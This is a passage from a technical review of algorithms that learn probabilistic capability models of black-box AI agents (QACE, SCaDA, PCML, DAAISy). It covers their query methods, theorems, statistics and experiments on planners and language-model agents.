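In phase one, QACE ignores the probabilities and learns each capability's preconditions and possible outcomes. For pick-item, the result would be the entry above without the three numbers. The number of such models is finite, so QACE can fill the slots by elimination, as the earlier algorithm did. The main difference is that QACE repeats each test and, if a statement becomes true in any repetition, records that as a possible effect.

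In phase two, it estimates the probabilities by counting:

```
probability of an outcome  =  times the outcome occurred / times the capability ran
```

If pick-item ran 50 times, and the robot picked up the item 36 times, lost its charge 9 times and changed nothing 5 times, the estimated probabilities are 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10. QACE needs no further questions in this phase because it kept the transitions from phase one.

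### Questions that allow for chance

A fixed plan is a poor question to ask this robot. If the plan is to pick up a can, drive to the dishwasher and put the can in, a failed pick-up makes the other two steps pointless. QACE therefore gives the robot a policy, which specifies what to do in each state that might arise. Each policy query has five parts, as shown in the example below, which is adapted from the paper.

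| Part of the query | Example |
|---|---|
| **Start state** | The robot and a soda can are at table 4, and the robot's arm is empty |
| **Policy** | If the arm is empty and the can is on the table, pick it up. If the robot holds the can elsewhere than at the dishwasher, go there. If it holds the can at the dishwasher, put it in |
| **Stopping condition** | The can is in the dishwasher |
| **Step limit** | 6 steps per run |
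| **Number of repetitions** | 5 runs |

The answer includes every transition from all five runs and whether the robot met the stopping condition at least once. If a pick-up changes nothing, picking up the can is still the policy's action for that state, so the robot tries again, up to the step limit.

QACE finds a useful policy by giving a planner the same kind of problem as the earlier algorithm did. The problem contains one copy of the world for each rival model, and the goal is a disagreement between the models. The planner must now allow for several outcomes at every step, which is called fully observable non-deterministic planning.

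The combined capability applies the same random outcome to both copies, so any difference between them comes from the slot under test. If each copy drew its own outcome, the robot could be holding the can in one copy and not in the other, even if the two models were identical.

The planner looks for a policy that reaches the goal whichever outcomes occur. In the extended version of the paper, *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Black-Box Sequential Decision-Making Systems*, Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023) argue that such a policy always exists when two models differ in a single slot. Their proof covers the last step of the policy but not how the robot gets there. Suppose a test requires the robot to be holding a can, and its arm is empty in every available start state. The policy has to begin with a pick-up, which may use up the robot's charge. The robot can only pick up, put down and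 move, and none of these restores the charge, so no policy can guarantee that the test will take place.

The interrogator doesn't need a guarantee, though. If the robot can retry whenever nothing changes, it has a 7 in 9 chance in each run of getting hold of the can before losing its charge. The chance that it loses its charge first in all five runs is (2/9)<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 in 1,800. A planner that accepted policies with a good chance of reaching the test would lose very little.

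### How many runs are enough?

If an outcome has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Pick-ups change nothing 10% of the time, so the chance of seeing that outcome at least once is 94.8% in 28 runs and 95.3% in 29.

| Probability of the outcome | Chance of seeing it in 5 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 67% | 14 |
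| **0.1** | 41% | 29 |
| **0.01** | 5% | 299 |
| **0.001** | 0.5% | 2,995 |

Verma and colleagues repeated each query five times. A single query would miss the 0.1 outcome more often than not, but each capability appears in many queries. In the extended version, they give the minimum number of samples per capability as twice the number of predicates times the number of repetitions. The café robot has five predicates, so pick-item would be sampled at least 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 times. The 0.1 outcome would appear at least once in 50 runs with probability 99.5%. In some of these samples, however, the interrogator has deliberately removed a precondition, so the robot can't pick up anything. If only half of the samples are real attempts, the probability falls to 93%.

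Rare outcomes are a bigger problem. If the robot breaks one glass in every hundred pick-ups, there is a 61% chance that 50 runs will show no breakage, and the learned model will then leave breakage out. That might be tolerable in a café, but for a robot that gives first aid, an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand could be the most important one in the model, and the interrogator would need almost 3,000 runs to have a good chance of finding it.

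Estimating a probability also takes many runs. The usual approximation for the error on 0.7 after 100 runs is:

```
standard error  =  √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100)  ≈  0.046
95% range       =  0.7 ± 1.96 × 0.046  ≈  0.61 to 0.79
```

That range matters more when a job has several steps. The true chance of picking up three plates in a row without a failed attempt is 34%, but a manager using the learned model could calculate anything from 23% to 49%. Halving the error requires four times as many runs, and reducing it to ±0.01 would require about 8,100 runs.

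QACE doesn't give such ranges for its estimates. Printing the number of runs next to each probability would be easy and would let users distinguish a 0.7 based on ten runs from one based on ten thousand.

### When the estimates converge

Verma and colleagues prove two theorems about QACE. The first guarantees that the model from phase one is sound and complete if the user's vocabulary contains exactly the predicates that the agent's true model needs. If some predicates are missing, the theorem guarantees only soundness.

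Completeness depends on the number of repetitions, although the theorem doesn't include it. If the robot sometimes breaks a glass but this never happens in the recorded runs, the model is incomplete. The proof assumes that an effect will "eventually be discovered", which is true only as the number of runs grows without limit. The soundness of the recorded outcomes is better supported, because each of them has actually happened.

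The second theorem is that the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones as the number of repetitions tends to infinity. It requires the right vocabulary, a sound and complete model from phase one, and outcomes that the interrogator can tell apart. The proof also assumes that the runs are independent and follow the same distribution.

The café robot shows why the vocabulary matters. If the user forgets to supply has-charge, losing the charge looks exactly like no change, so counting would give a probability of 0.7 for a successful pick-up and 0.3 for no change. Retrying after a failure would then seem sensible, even though in two out of three such failures the robot has no charge left and every further attempt will fail.

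Whether outcomes can be told apart can depend on the start state. Suppose the robot sometimes spills a drink on the table as it picks up a glass. The interrogator can count the spills if the table starts clean, but if it is already wet, the described state after the pick-up is the same with or without a spill. The theorem requires at least one state from which every outcome is distinguishable, and its proof counts only the runs that start from such states. The published algorithm divides by all the runs of a capability, so its estimates could be wrong even after very many runs. Leaving out runs that start from states where the outcomes can't all be distinguished would fix this.

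Even a correct probability is an average over details that the vocabulary omits. A robot might pick up a can 90% of the time from the middle of a table and 50% of the time from the edge. If the vocabulary has only "the can is on the table", and half the runs start from each position, the estimate will be 70%. In a café that always puts its cans near the edge, the robot would succeed only 50% of the time.

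### Measuring the error

A learned model can have all the right outcomes and slightly wrong probabilities, so Verma and colleagues also measure how far it is from the agent's true model. Their measure, the variational distance, is:

```
δ(T′, M)  =  (1 / |D|) · Σ | P_T′(s′ | s, c) − P_M(s′ | s, c) |
```

Here T′ is the agent's true model in the user's vocabulary and M is the learned model. D is a set of test transitions generated from T′, each consisting of a state s, a capability c and the next state s′. For each transition, the formula finds the gap between the probabilities that the two models give to s′, then averages these gaps over D. A distance of 0 means that the probabilities agree on every test transition.

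Here is a test set of ten pick-ups, with made-up estimates:

| Outcome | True probability | Learned probability | Gap | Times in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Item picked up** | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 7 |
| **Charge lost** | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 2 |
| **No change** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |

The distance is (7 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.05 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 0.045.

Because the test transitions come from the agent's normal behaviour, errors about rare events have little effect on the measure. If the robot breaks one glass in a hundred, and the learned model counts those cases as successful pick-ups, the distance is only about 0.007, which would look like a perfect model on a graph. The measure can also miss a false prediction about what the robot can do. If the test set contains only attempts that the robot was able to carry out, the distance does not increase when a model wrongly predicts that the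 robot can pick up cans from across the room.

### Five agents and one baseline

The researchers tested QACE on five simulated agents. The café robot was a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, and it used a planner that worked out both its tasks and its arm movements. Its simulator stored the position and orientation of every object as continuous numbers. The other four agents used standard planning programs for uncertain domains:

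- a warehouse robot that stacks boxes
- a driver that may get a flat tyre
- a first responder that brings water and first aid to victims
- a controller for several lifts

For each agent, QACE learned from a single problem with at most seven objects, and the researchers then tested the learned model on problems with twice as many objects. They report a variational distance of approximately zero for all five agents. With the minimum of 50 runs, an estimate of a probability of 0.7 would typically be off by about 0.05. Either the agents ran each capability much more often, or "approximately zero" includes errors of this size.

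For comparison, they used GLIB, a program that learns by setting itself random goals. *GLIB* (Chitnis, Silver and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm whose goal is to hold a blue block. According to its current model, it can pick the block up. It tries and fails because a purple block is on top, and from this and earlier data it learns that it can pick up a block only if nothing is on top. GLIB chooses only goals it has never reached, adds an action to try once it reaches the goal, and takes a random action when it can't find a plan. It comes in a lifted version, with goals such as "hold some block", and a grounded one, with goals such as "hold block 3".

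The café robot's software did not work with GLIB, so the comparison covers the other four agents. Each method had up to four hours and ran 30 times per agent. QACE finished much sooner than GLIB for three of the four agents. GLIB was slightly faster for the warehouse robot, which Verma and colleagues attribute to that agent having few capabilities. To match grounded GLIB's best accuracy, QACE needed at most 4% as many samples.

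The grounded and lifted versions of GLIB failed for different reasons. According to the paper's extended version, grounded GLIB often got stuck because a wrong model led it to make the same plan repeatedly. Lifted GLIB spent so long choosing goals that it took very few steps before time ran out.

The accuracy scores in this comparison can favour a model that ignores the less likely outcomes. GLIB can learn several rules for one capability, which made the formula above unusable, so the researchers drew 3,500 test transitions and sampled each model's prediction of the next state from its own probabilities. The score was the share of wrong predictions. On pick-item, even a perfect model would be wrong 46% of the time, because its prediction matches the real outcome with probability 0.7<sup>2</sup> + 0.2<sup>2</sup> + 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 0.54. A model that always predicted a successful pick-up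 would be wrong only 30% of the time. The exact distance is therefore better evidence that QACE learned the right probabilities.

GLIB is also a fairly weak baseline on large problems. In *Guided Exploration for Efficient Relational Model Learning*, Feng, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested it on a baking task with up to 2,523 possible actions, where making two soufflés can take more than 26 steps. GLIB's performance dropped sharply with even modest increases in difficulty. Their own method, which did much better, started from demonstrations of every important effect, then sent the agent to states where the learned preconditions were wrong. But it found those states by consulting the true model, which isn't available for a black-box agent. QACE doesn't need the true model, because it looks for similarly informative states by comparing two of its own candidate models. Feng and colleagues did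 not test QACE, so their results don't show whether it could handle the baking task.

QACE's success on larger problems is unsurprising. Its models are lifted, so a correct rule for picking up a can applies whether there is one can or twenty. The four agents built on standard planning problems also follow rules that don't depend on the number of objects. But a physical robot might drop more plates when the table is crowded, and a rule with fixed probabilities can't represent that.

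### Capabilities without names

QACE needs the names of the capabilities in advance. The café robot comes with a list of instructions (pick-item, place-item and move), and the interrogator only has to find out what each one does. *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity* (Verma, Karia and colleagues, 2023), a workshop paper from the same year, removes this requirement. Its program, SCaDA, finds candidate capabilities in recorded runs, as iCaML did for deterministic games, and then learns their descriptions with policy queries.

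Chance makes it harder to decide what counts as one capability. When Link attacks Ganon in the Zelda game, he may kill Ganon, or Ganon may kill him. The traces show two different changes, and SCaDA has to determine whether they are two capabilities or two outcomes of one. Earlier programs merged changes with the same preconditions, but this can combine different capabilities, such as throwing a cup at a wall and putting it gently on a table, which both require a cup in the hand.

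SCaDA has the agent repeat each change many times. It merges two changes only if attempts at each one sometimes produce the other. If the robot never smashes a cup while trying to put it down, throwing and putting down remain separate.

This is a sensible test, but it could fail when one of the outcomes is bad for the agent. To check both directions, SCaDA must also ask the agent to reach the state where Link is dead. An agent that can pursue this goal might stand next to Ganon and wait. Link would never kill Ganon in these attempts, so SCaDA would list "get killed" as a separate capability instead of a risk of attacking. A user who read the entry for attacking would not learn that it can get Link killed.

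The experiments don't show how often this happens. SCaDA used 528 queries for Zelda, 592 for Escape, 849 for the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and 34 for the driver with the flat tyres. The researchers had a true model only for the driver, and there SCaDA found both capabilities correctly whenever the initial traces were sufficient. They don't report how accurate the learned models were for the three games. A fairly simple check, which they suggest for future work, would be to plan with the learned models and count how often the plans work.

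## Does the method work on neural-network agents?

The café robot ran a planner, and the agents in the iCaML tests followed a search algorithm or handwritten rules. Such agents behave fairly consistently, so a planner that can fetch a key from one room can usually fetch it from a similar room. We can't assume the same of a neural network, and many of the agents people now want to assess are neural networks.

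In December 2025, Bramblett and colleagues published Probabilistic Capability Model Learning (PCML), a program that discovers an agent's capabilities and estimates how likely each outcome is. They tested it on agents built on two language models, a vision model and a reinforcement-learning policy (a network trained by trial and error), and on a classical planner. PCML found limits in these agents, some of them surprising, but only after Bramblett and colleagues abandoned lifted rules.

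### From instructions to rules

PCML begins with a random walk in the simulator and records every change that the user's vocabulary can express. Each change suggests an intent, meaning a change that the agent might be able to make on request. If the green block lands on the yellow one during the walk, "green on yellow" becomes an intent. PCML then proposes the same change for all other objects of the same type, so with four blocks, seeing one block land on another yields 12 intents. The agent may be unable to achieve some of these, which PCML can find out by asking for them. PCML adds more intents whenever it observes new changes.

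In PCML, a capability is whatever the agent does when given an intent as its instruction. SCaDA had to determine whether "Link kills Ganon" and "Ganon kills Link" were two capabilities or two outcomes of one. PCML avoids this problem because if the instruction is to kill Ganon and Link dies, his death is one outcome of that instruction.

The same instruction can also lead to different results from different starting points, so one list of preconditions is not enough. PCML writes several rules for each capability. Each rule, called a conditional effect, has a condition on the start state and a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Here is what PCML learned about the GPT-4.1-mini agent's attempts to get the blue key, which lies in the south-west quarter of its grid:

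```
get the blue key
   if the agent starts in the north-west quarter:
        80%  it gets the key
        20%  it does not
   if the agent starts near the key, in the south-west quarter:
        it does not get the key
```

Few users would guess that the agent does better when it starts further away. A condition can also contain "or", so PCML can express that the heavy package needs a ramp or a forklift. The Agent Interrogation Algorithm would get this case wrong.

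To find the rules, PCML groups the states in which it has given an instruction by the set of effects they have led to. Each group becomes one rule. This leaves open how far a rule extends beyond the states in its group.

### Two models of the same evidence

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a dock with a package, and PCML tells it to put the package in the truck. The three possible states differ only in whether the fuel tank is full, half full or empty. PCML has tried this instruction 25 times in each of two states.

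| Tank | Result of the runs | Pessimistic model | Optimistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full** | loaded 20 times, no change 5 times | loaded or no change | loaded or no change |
| **Empty** | no change 25 times | no change | no change |
| **Half full** | not tried | no prediction | loaded or no change |

The full and the empty tank led to different sets of effects, so they form two groups, each with its own rule. In the pessimistic model, a rule's condition accepts only the states in its own group. In the optimistic model, it accepts every state not shown to belong to another group. The condition for loading is therefore "the tank is full" in the pessimistic model and "the tank is not empty" in the optimistic one. A half-full tank meets the optimistic conditions of both rules, so the optimistic model allows any outcome listed in either rule.

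The two models correspond to the cautious and optimistic ends of the range in Aineto and Scala's VSLAM, and PCML tests cases where they differ. In this example they differ only on the half-full tank, so PCML tries that next. It groups the half-full tank with the full one if the robot sometimes loads the package and sometimes doesn't, and with the empty one if the robot never loads it. Either way, the two models then match.

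PCML returns the pessimistic model, which Bramblett and colleagues consider safer for states that nobody has tried. However, this model generalises very little. Suppose the robot has loaded a blue package with a full tank and a red package with half a tank. Stern and Juba's elimination rule would drop both colour and fuel level as conditions, so the resulting model would predict success for a blue package with half a tank. The pessimistic model would make no prediction, because its condition is in effect a list of the states in which the robot has been seen to behave that way. With many objects, this list could also become too long for a user to read.

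### Searching for a disagreement

In a larger world, the agent may need several steps to reach a state on which the two models disagree. PCML therefore uses policy queries, as QACE does. To reach a state where the tank is half full, the policy might have the robot make a delivery and return before trying to load.

To find such a policy, PCML uses Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method for games and planning. It grows a tree of possible sequences of capabilities by simulating one run after another, here with the two learned models in place of the agent. A run earns a reward when the models' predictions come apart. At each branch, the search picks the capability with the highest value of

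```
Q(s, c)  +  κ · √( ln N(s) / N(s, c) )
```

Q is the estimated reward for using capability c in state s, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited that state, and N(s, c) is the number of times it has tried c there. The constant κ is √2 in the experiments. Suppose the search has visited a state 100 times. One capability has an estimated reward of 0.5 after 60 tries, and another has 0.3 after five. Their scores are about 0.89 and 1.66, so the search tries the second one next. After 1,000 rounds, PCML stops exploring, and the agent's policy is to use the capability with the highest Q in each state.

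QACE's planner required a policy guaranteed to reach a disagreement, but PCML accepts one that is only likely to reach it. This makes PCML better suited to erratic agents, for which no policy can guarantee a disagreement.

Bramblett and colleagues built two versions of the search. One, PCML-E, tracks the exact probability of every state under each model. Its reward is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any set of states. If one model predicts that loading will succeed with probability 0.8 and the other predicts with certainty that nothing will change, the distance is 0.8.

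PCML-S follows sampled states instead. It gives a reward of 1 to a state that is possible under only one model and stops simulating there, since the agent would refute the other model by reaching that state. It continues only from states that are possible under both models. This usually takes less computation, but PCML-S gives no reward when the models differ only in how probable they make an outcome.

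The choice of start state also directs the agent towards unfamiliar states. PCML usually starts the next query from one of the states where the last query ended, and prefers those it has seen least. If three end states have appeared 9, 4 and 1 times in the data, it chooses them with probabilities of about 6%, 38% and 56%. It returns to the simulator's reset state when the agent has wandered too far. The agent has therefore reached every start state before, so PCML never needs the impossible start states that caused trouble for the Agent Interrogation Algorithm.

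### What the theorems need

Bramblett and colleagues prove five theorems. In the main text, they state in Theorem 1 that, with respect to the transitions PCML has observed, the optimistic model is sound and the pessimistic model is both sound and complete. In the appendix, they instead prove that the optimistic model is complete, which is correct. It can't be sound with respect to those transitions because, in the truck example, it allows loading with half a tank before anyone has seen that happen.

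Both models are complete. The start state of every observed transition belongs to some group, and that group's rule includes the effect that followed. Both models accept the state, so both allow the transition. The pessimistic model is also sound because it accepts only states that PCML has tried, and each of those states has produced every effect in its group's rule.

Theorem 2 shows that some finite set of further transitions would make the two models agree. This follows because the number of described states is finite, but that number can easily exceed a billion, so the theorem is little help in planning an assessment.

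According to Theorem 3, when the two models agree, they match the agent's true model, provided that the vocabulary can express the true model and PCML has sampled every possible effect. The sampling condition is hard to meet. A model can be incomplete because PCML never tried a certain state, or because it tried the state and an unlikely outcome didn't occur. The two models disagree about an untried state but not about a missing outcome, because even the optimistic model contains only effects that have already happened somewhere.

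Suppose the robot drops the package in one loading out of a hundred, and no drop has occurred so far. PCML could try all three fuel levels and end up with two models that agree completely but both leave out dropped packages. In the experiments, PCML ran each query 25 times, which would miss the drop 78% of the time. Later queries may repeat the same instruction and reduce this risk, but the search isn't directed back to states where the models agree. When the search finds no disagreement, PCML runs a random policy, which gives missing outcomes another chance to appear.

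Under the broader Theorem 5, when the two models agree, any model that is complete with respect to the observations must also be the agent's true model. The theorem omits the condition that PCML has sampled every effect, but its proof relies on the data containing every possible transition. Without that condition, the dropped package is a counterexample. Even with it, the theorem is too broad, because a model that allowed the robot to do anything would be complete. The theorem needs to cover only models that lie between the pessimistic and the optimistic one.

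According to Theorem 4, the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones as the number of samples grows. Its proof counts outcomes separately for each start state, but a rule has one set of probabilities for all the states it covers. If the robot loads successfully 80% of the time with a full tank and 20% with half a tank, the two states have the same possible effects and belong to the same group, but averaging their results would give a probability that is wrong for both. The guarantee therefore seems to need either separate counts for each state or groups in which every state has the same probabilities.

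### The agents and the tests

The GPT-4.1-mini agent acts in MiniGrid, a grid world with doors, keys and lava. Its grid is seven by seven cells, with two locked doors and a blue key that opens one of them. The second agent, SayCan, is a simulated robot arm on a mobile base, with four blocks and a cup on a table. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, chooses among the robot's ready-made skills, such as picking up and placing a yellow block. The vision model, Phi-4, receives a picture of three blocks and a list of legal actions, and returns one action. The reinforcement-learning agent cooks in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen. The classical planner, LAO*, works in standard domains that involve chance.

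For comparison, Bramblett and colleagues replaced PCML's chosen policies with random sequences of 30 capabilities and kept the rest of the program. This is a fairer test of the value of asking questions than the earlier comparison between the Agent Interrogation Algorithm and FAMA, because both versions learn from their data in the same way. The time limit was two days for most tests, 12 hours for MiniGrid and three hours for Overcooked. PCML could stop early if 20 queries in a row revealed nothing new. The researchers repeated each test ten times, or five times for MiniGrid, SayCan and Overcooked.

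Nobody has the true model of a language-model agent, so the researchers estimated the variational distance by comparing two sets of runs. They gave the agent 1,000 sequences of 10 to 30 capabilities and recorded the transitions. Then they ran the same sequences on the learned model and calculated

```
distance  =  (1 / |T|) · Σ | share in the agent's runs  −  share in the model's runs |
```

T contains every distinct transition in either set. Each share is the fraction of attempts from the same state with the same capability that ended the same way.

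This measure fixes two weaknesses of the one used for QACE. The distance now increases when the model predicts a transition that the agent never makes, and rare transitions count as much as common ones. But the measure is noisy. If a capability has two equally likely outcomes and is sampled once from the agent and once from a perfect model, the outcomes will differ half the time, and the distance will then be as large as possible.

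| Agent | World | PCML compared with random questions |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | MiniGrid | about 60% lower distance |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | SayCan robot | about 20% lower distance |
| **Reinforcement learning** | Overcooked | 60% lower distance |
| **Phi-4 vision model** | Pictures of blocks | faster at first, then levelled off |
| **LAO\* planner** | Blocksworld | same distance with 19 times fewer executions |

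Choosing the questions clearly helped, especially where the agent could reach some states only by a particular route. In the first-responder domain, several transitions required specific sequences of capabilities. PCML found these transitions consistently, but the random version didn't, which left it with a distance above 0.6.

The advantage was smaller for agents that behave erratically. SayCan's outcomes vary so much that a carefully planned query often doesn't get the robot to the state it was meant to test. The Phi-4 agent had the same problem. PCML-S was the better version in most domains, but PCML-E did better in Overcooked, where the simulated runs had few states in common and sampling saved little work.

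The percentages compare PCML with a weak alternative, and they don't show how accurate its models are. A 60% reduction could take the distance from 0.5 to 0.2, which would still be a large error for a user relying on the probabilities. A program that prefers the states and capabilities it has tried least would have been a stronger comparison, and would have shown how much of the gain came from comparing the two models.

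### What the learned models revealed

SayCan's entry for putting the green block on the yellow one shows why a full model is more useful than a success rate, which leaves out what the robot does when it fails. From the position the entry describes, the robot succeeds in about 6% of attempts and picks up the whole tower in 40%. It also sometimes knocks towers over or takes them apart.

Part of the cause is the robot's object detector, which often mistakes the yellow block for the green one when the two are close together. PCML describes the whole system, so its entry can't show which component is at fault, but it showed the designers where to investigate.

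Users can also combine entries to assess a plan. The MiniGrid agent fails to pick up the blue key from nearby, and sending it to the north-west quarter first would be a poor workaround, because the entry for that instruction shows that the agent gets there only 10% of the time.

The LAO* planner's entry for placing block A is harder to interpret. The planner always puts A on C if C is clear, and otherwise on B. Both placements satisfy the instruction, and the planner breaks the tie the same way every time, but a reader could conclude that it cannot put A on B while C is clear. Models learned from traces also confuse preference with ability, and asking questions has not removed the problem. An instruction to put A on B in particular would show whether the planner can do so while C is clear. Bramblett and colleagues leave the general problem of telling preferences from real constraints to future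 work.

### The failures that went unmeasured

Before measuring the distance, Bramblett and colleagues removed every rule that failed to achieve its intent and every capability that the agent had never achieved, so that they could concentrate on what the agents can do. But users may care most about what an agent can't do. One of the paper's most interesting findings, that the MiniGrid agent fails to get the key from nearby, is the kind of rule the evaluation removed. PCML learns such rules and users can read them, but the published distances provide no evidence that they are accurate.

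The choice may have a practical reason. An agent that can't do what it is told may wander and end up almost anywhere, and since every distinct transition has equal weight, the resulting transitions could dominate the average. Reporting separate distances for successful and failing rules would have avoided this without hiding anything.

### Why lifted rules failed

QACE learned lifted rules for planning agents, and these still worked when Verma and colleagues doubled the number of objects. Bramblett and colleagues also tried lifted rules in an earlier version of PCML, but the resulting models had poor variational distances. The MiniGrid agent could pick up the key from some quarters of the grid but not from others, even though the quarters were connected in the same way. A lifted rule such as "the agent can get a key from any neighbouring quarter" was therefore wrong, so PCML now learns grounded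 rules about particular objects and places.

A grounded model needs far more entries and testing than a lifted one. For the four blocks on SayCan's table, one lifted rule would cover all 12 ways of putting one block on another, but PCML has to learn each separately. With ten blocks, it would have to learn 90. PCML does generalise across objects when it proposes intents, since a wrong guess there wastes only a few trials.

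Bramblett and colleagues conclude that these agents' capabilities are "not liftable". The cause may be the agents, but it could also be the vocabulary, which records only which quarter the agent and the key are in. Two quarters with the same connections can differ in where the lava, walls and doors are, so the agent might be responding sensibly to a difference that the vocabulary leaves out. A simple test would be to run the agent in a mirror image of the same grid. If it fails in the mirrored places, a finer vocabulary might make lifted rules work. If it fails somewhere else, the agent does treat equivalent situations differently.

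### Related work in 2026

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that only observes language-model agents, without questioning them. The method turns recorded runs into finite-state machines, which are diagrams of states with arrows between them. It gives each message in a run a short label, such as "search" or "edit", and creates one state per label, plus a starting state. An arrow from "search" to "edit" means that the agent has edited directly after searching. On twelve public datasets, the method produced machines with only 7 to 43 states, each in under a second.

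These machines help predict an agent's next step and whether its run will fail. Their best score for predicting failure on any dataset was 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the arrows only show which steps tend to follow others. A user would learn that the agent often edits after searching, but not what an edit requires or changes, so they couldn't tell from the machine whether the agent could do a job it has never attempted.

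A single machine perfectly fitted the runs of four language models on a customer-service benchmark. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape the pattern of behaviour more than the language model does. If so, an assessor might be able to reuse part of a symbolic model when a developer swaps one language model for another. However, the perfect fit is weak support because the machine was built from runs of all four models, so it already included the behaviour of each. Building it from three and testing it on the fourth would be more convincing.

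In *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the vocabulary. It reads the traces, proposes categories for the agent's actions and observations, merges those that mean the same thing, and then labels every step. A separate algorithm learns a Markov chain, a state diagram with a probability on each arrow. It can give the same label two different states if the agent behaves differently afterwards, so the chain can reflect what the agent did earlier. This may matter for language-model agents, whose choices can depend on the whole conversation so far, whereas PCML's rules depend only on the present state. However, labels chosen by a language model lack the fixed test, which anyone can check, that each of PCML's predicates has.

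OHCAM, the program that samples candidate models to choose its trials, is closer to PCML in what it learns. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* gives the example of a robot wiping a plate. The plate gets cleaner if the sponge is clean and dirtier if the sponge is dirty, and any can standing on the plate falls off. OHCAM starts with the simplest condition for each effect and adds another only when the data require it. A wrong prediction lowers a candidate's score without eliminating it, so one misread image does little harm.

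Short conditions like these would be easier to read than PCML's lists of states. They would also cover untried states, but would sometimes be wrong about them, especially for agents as irregular as the one in MiniGrid. OHCAM has so far learned only single actions, including some on a real robot arm, not the capabilities of an agent that makes its own plans.

### Older models and newer ones

GPT-4.1-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 were small models even when Bramblett and colleagues tested them, and they are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Their failures are little evidence of what current agents can do. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa (2025) gave language models 360 new planning tasks. GPT-3.5 solved none, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best classical planner solved 234.

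Language models no longer have much trouble with blocks either, at least in text. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 hard Blocksworld problems, while the planner Fast Downward solved 13 within the five-minute limit. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) cites tests in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made valid plans for up to 477 blocks. These tasks came with a complete written description of the rules. SayCan had to rely on its object detector, and a better language model would not fix a detector that confuses yellow with green.

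A more capable agent could be easier to model if it fetched the key from every quarter of the grid, because the rules for the different quarters would then be the same and lifting might work. It would also be harder to model in one respect, because its failures would be rarer. PCML is very unlikely to miss a failure that happens in 94% of attempts, but if a newer agent picked up the whole tower in only 1% of attempts, a query with 25 runs would usually miss it.

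## What if the agent changes after it has been assessed?

A correct model of a delivery robot can become wrong if the manufacturer updates the robot's software. The robot may also change because it adapts to its user or because a sensor fails. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which stays fixed after certification, with AI systems, which keep changing through fine-tuning, retraining and new tools, sometimes without notice.

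Most of the old model is probably still right, so the manager may not need to have the robot interrogated again from scratch. There may also be too little time to do so. *Tree-Based Adaptive Model Learning* (2022), which is about learning models of software, points out that systems often change faster than a program can learn them from scratch.

*Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) presents DAAISy (Differential Assessment of AI Systems), a program that starts from the old model and a few traces of the updated agent. It marks the slots that may have changed, queries the agent about those, and copies the rest from the old model. It assumes deterministic outcomes, fully visible states and an unchanged vocabulary. If the update adds an action, DAAISy adds it to the old model with no preconditions or effects.

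### Gained abilities

Suppose the old robot could load only an empty truck, but the updated robot can add a second package. In the old model, "truck empty" is a precondition of load_truck, and loading makes it false. In the new trace, the robot loads a truck that already holds a package, so "truck empty" is false before and after loading. Only three of the seven possible roles fit this observation, and the old role is not one of them. DAAISy therefore marks both of the statement's slots in load_truck.

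Sometimes the trace also gives the new values. If it also includes a loading into an empty truck, the only role that fits both observations is that the truck need not be empty beforehand and is not empty afterwards. DAAISy can then fill in both slots without asking any questions.

This works only if the robot uses its new ability during a recorded run. If it carries one package per trip in every recorded run, the old model still fits every trace and DAAISy finds nothing to mark.

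### Lost abilities

A lost ability is harder to find, because a trace contains what the agent did and leaves out what it could no longer do. Suppose that after the update the robot can load only with the handbrake on. It starts beside the package with the brake off:

```
old model's shortest plan:   load, drive
new trace:                   set brake, load, release brake, drive
```

The old model allows every step of the new trace and predicts every result correctly. The only clue is that the robot took four steps where two used to be enough. If the robot always uses the shortest plan it can, the two-step plan must have stopped working.

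DAAISy looks for this clue by taking pairs of states from the trace and using the old model to plan from one to the other. A trace of ten actions has 11 states, which allows up to 55 comparisons. If the old model's plan is shorter than what the agent did, DAAISy finds the first step at which the two differ and marks every slot of the old plan's action at that step. Here that action is load_truck, the one that changed.

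The clue depends on where the trace ends, because both plans have to reach the same complete state. If the trace stopped just after the loading, the brake would still be on. The old model's plan would also take two steps to reach that state, so DAAISy would detect no difference.

The first action that differs between the old plan and the new trace isn't always one that has changed, though Nayyar and colleagues argue that it must either have become impossible or have lost some of its effects. Suppose the robot can no longer load by hand and has to take a trolley from the depot before it sets out. The old plan is to drive to the package, load it by hand and drive back. In the new trace, the robot takes the trolley, drives out, loads with the trolley, drives back and puts the trolley away. The two differ at the first step, so DAAISy would mark the drive action, which still works as before, and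 leave loading by hand, which did change, unmarked.

The method also requires an agent with a mode in which it always finds the shortest plan. A classical planner may have such a mode, but a robot with a learned policy or an agent built on a language model usually doesn't. The manager also can't check from outside whether a plan was the shortest available. An agent that takes detours for reasons other than having changed would set off false alarms. These wouldn't make the model wrong, because DAAISy questions the agent about the marked slots, but they would use up questions that the method was meant to save.

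### Asking about the marked slots

DAAISy compares three copies of the model for each marked slot, as the Agent Interrogation Algorithm does. If the action appears in the trace, DAAISy builds the question from the state recorded before the action. It removes the statement being tested and has the agent try the action again. The robot fails to load with the brake off, which leaves only the copy that requires the brake. If the action doesn't appear in the trace, DAAISy uses the original algorithm's method to find a question on which two copies disagree.

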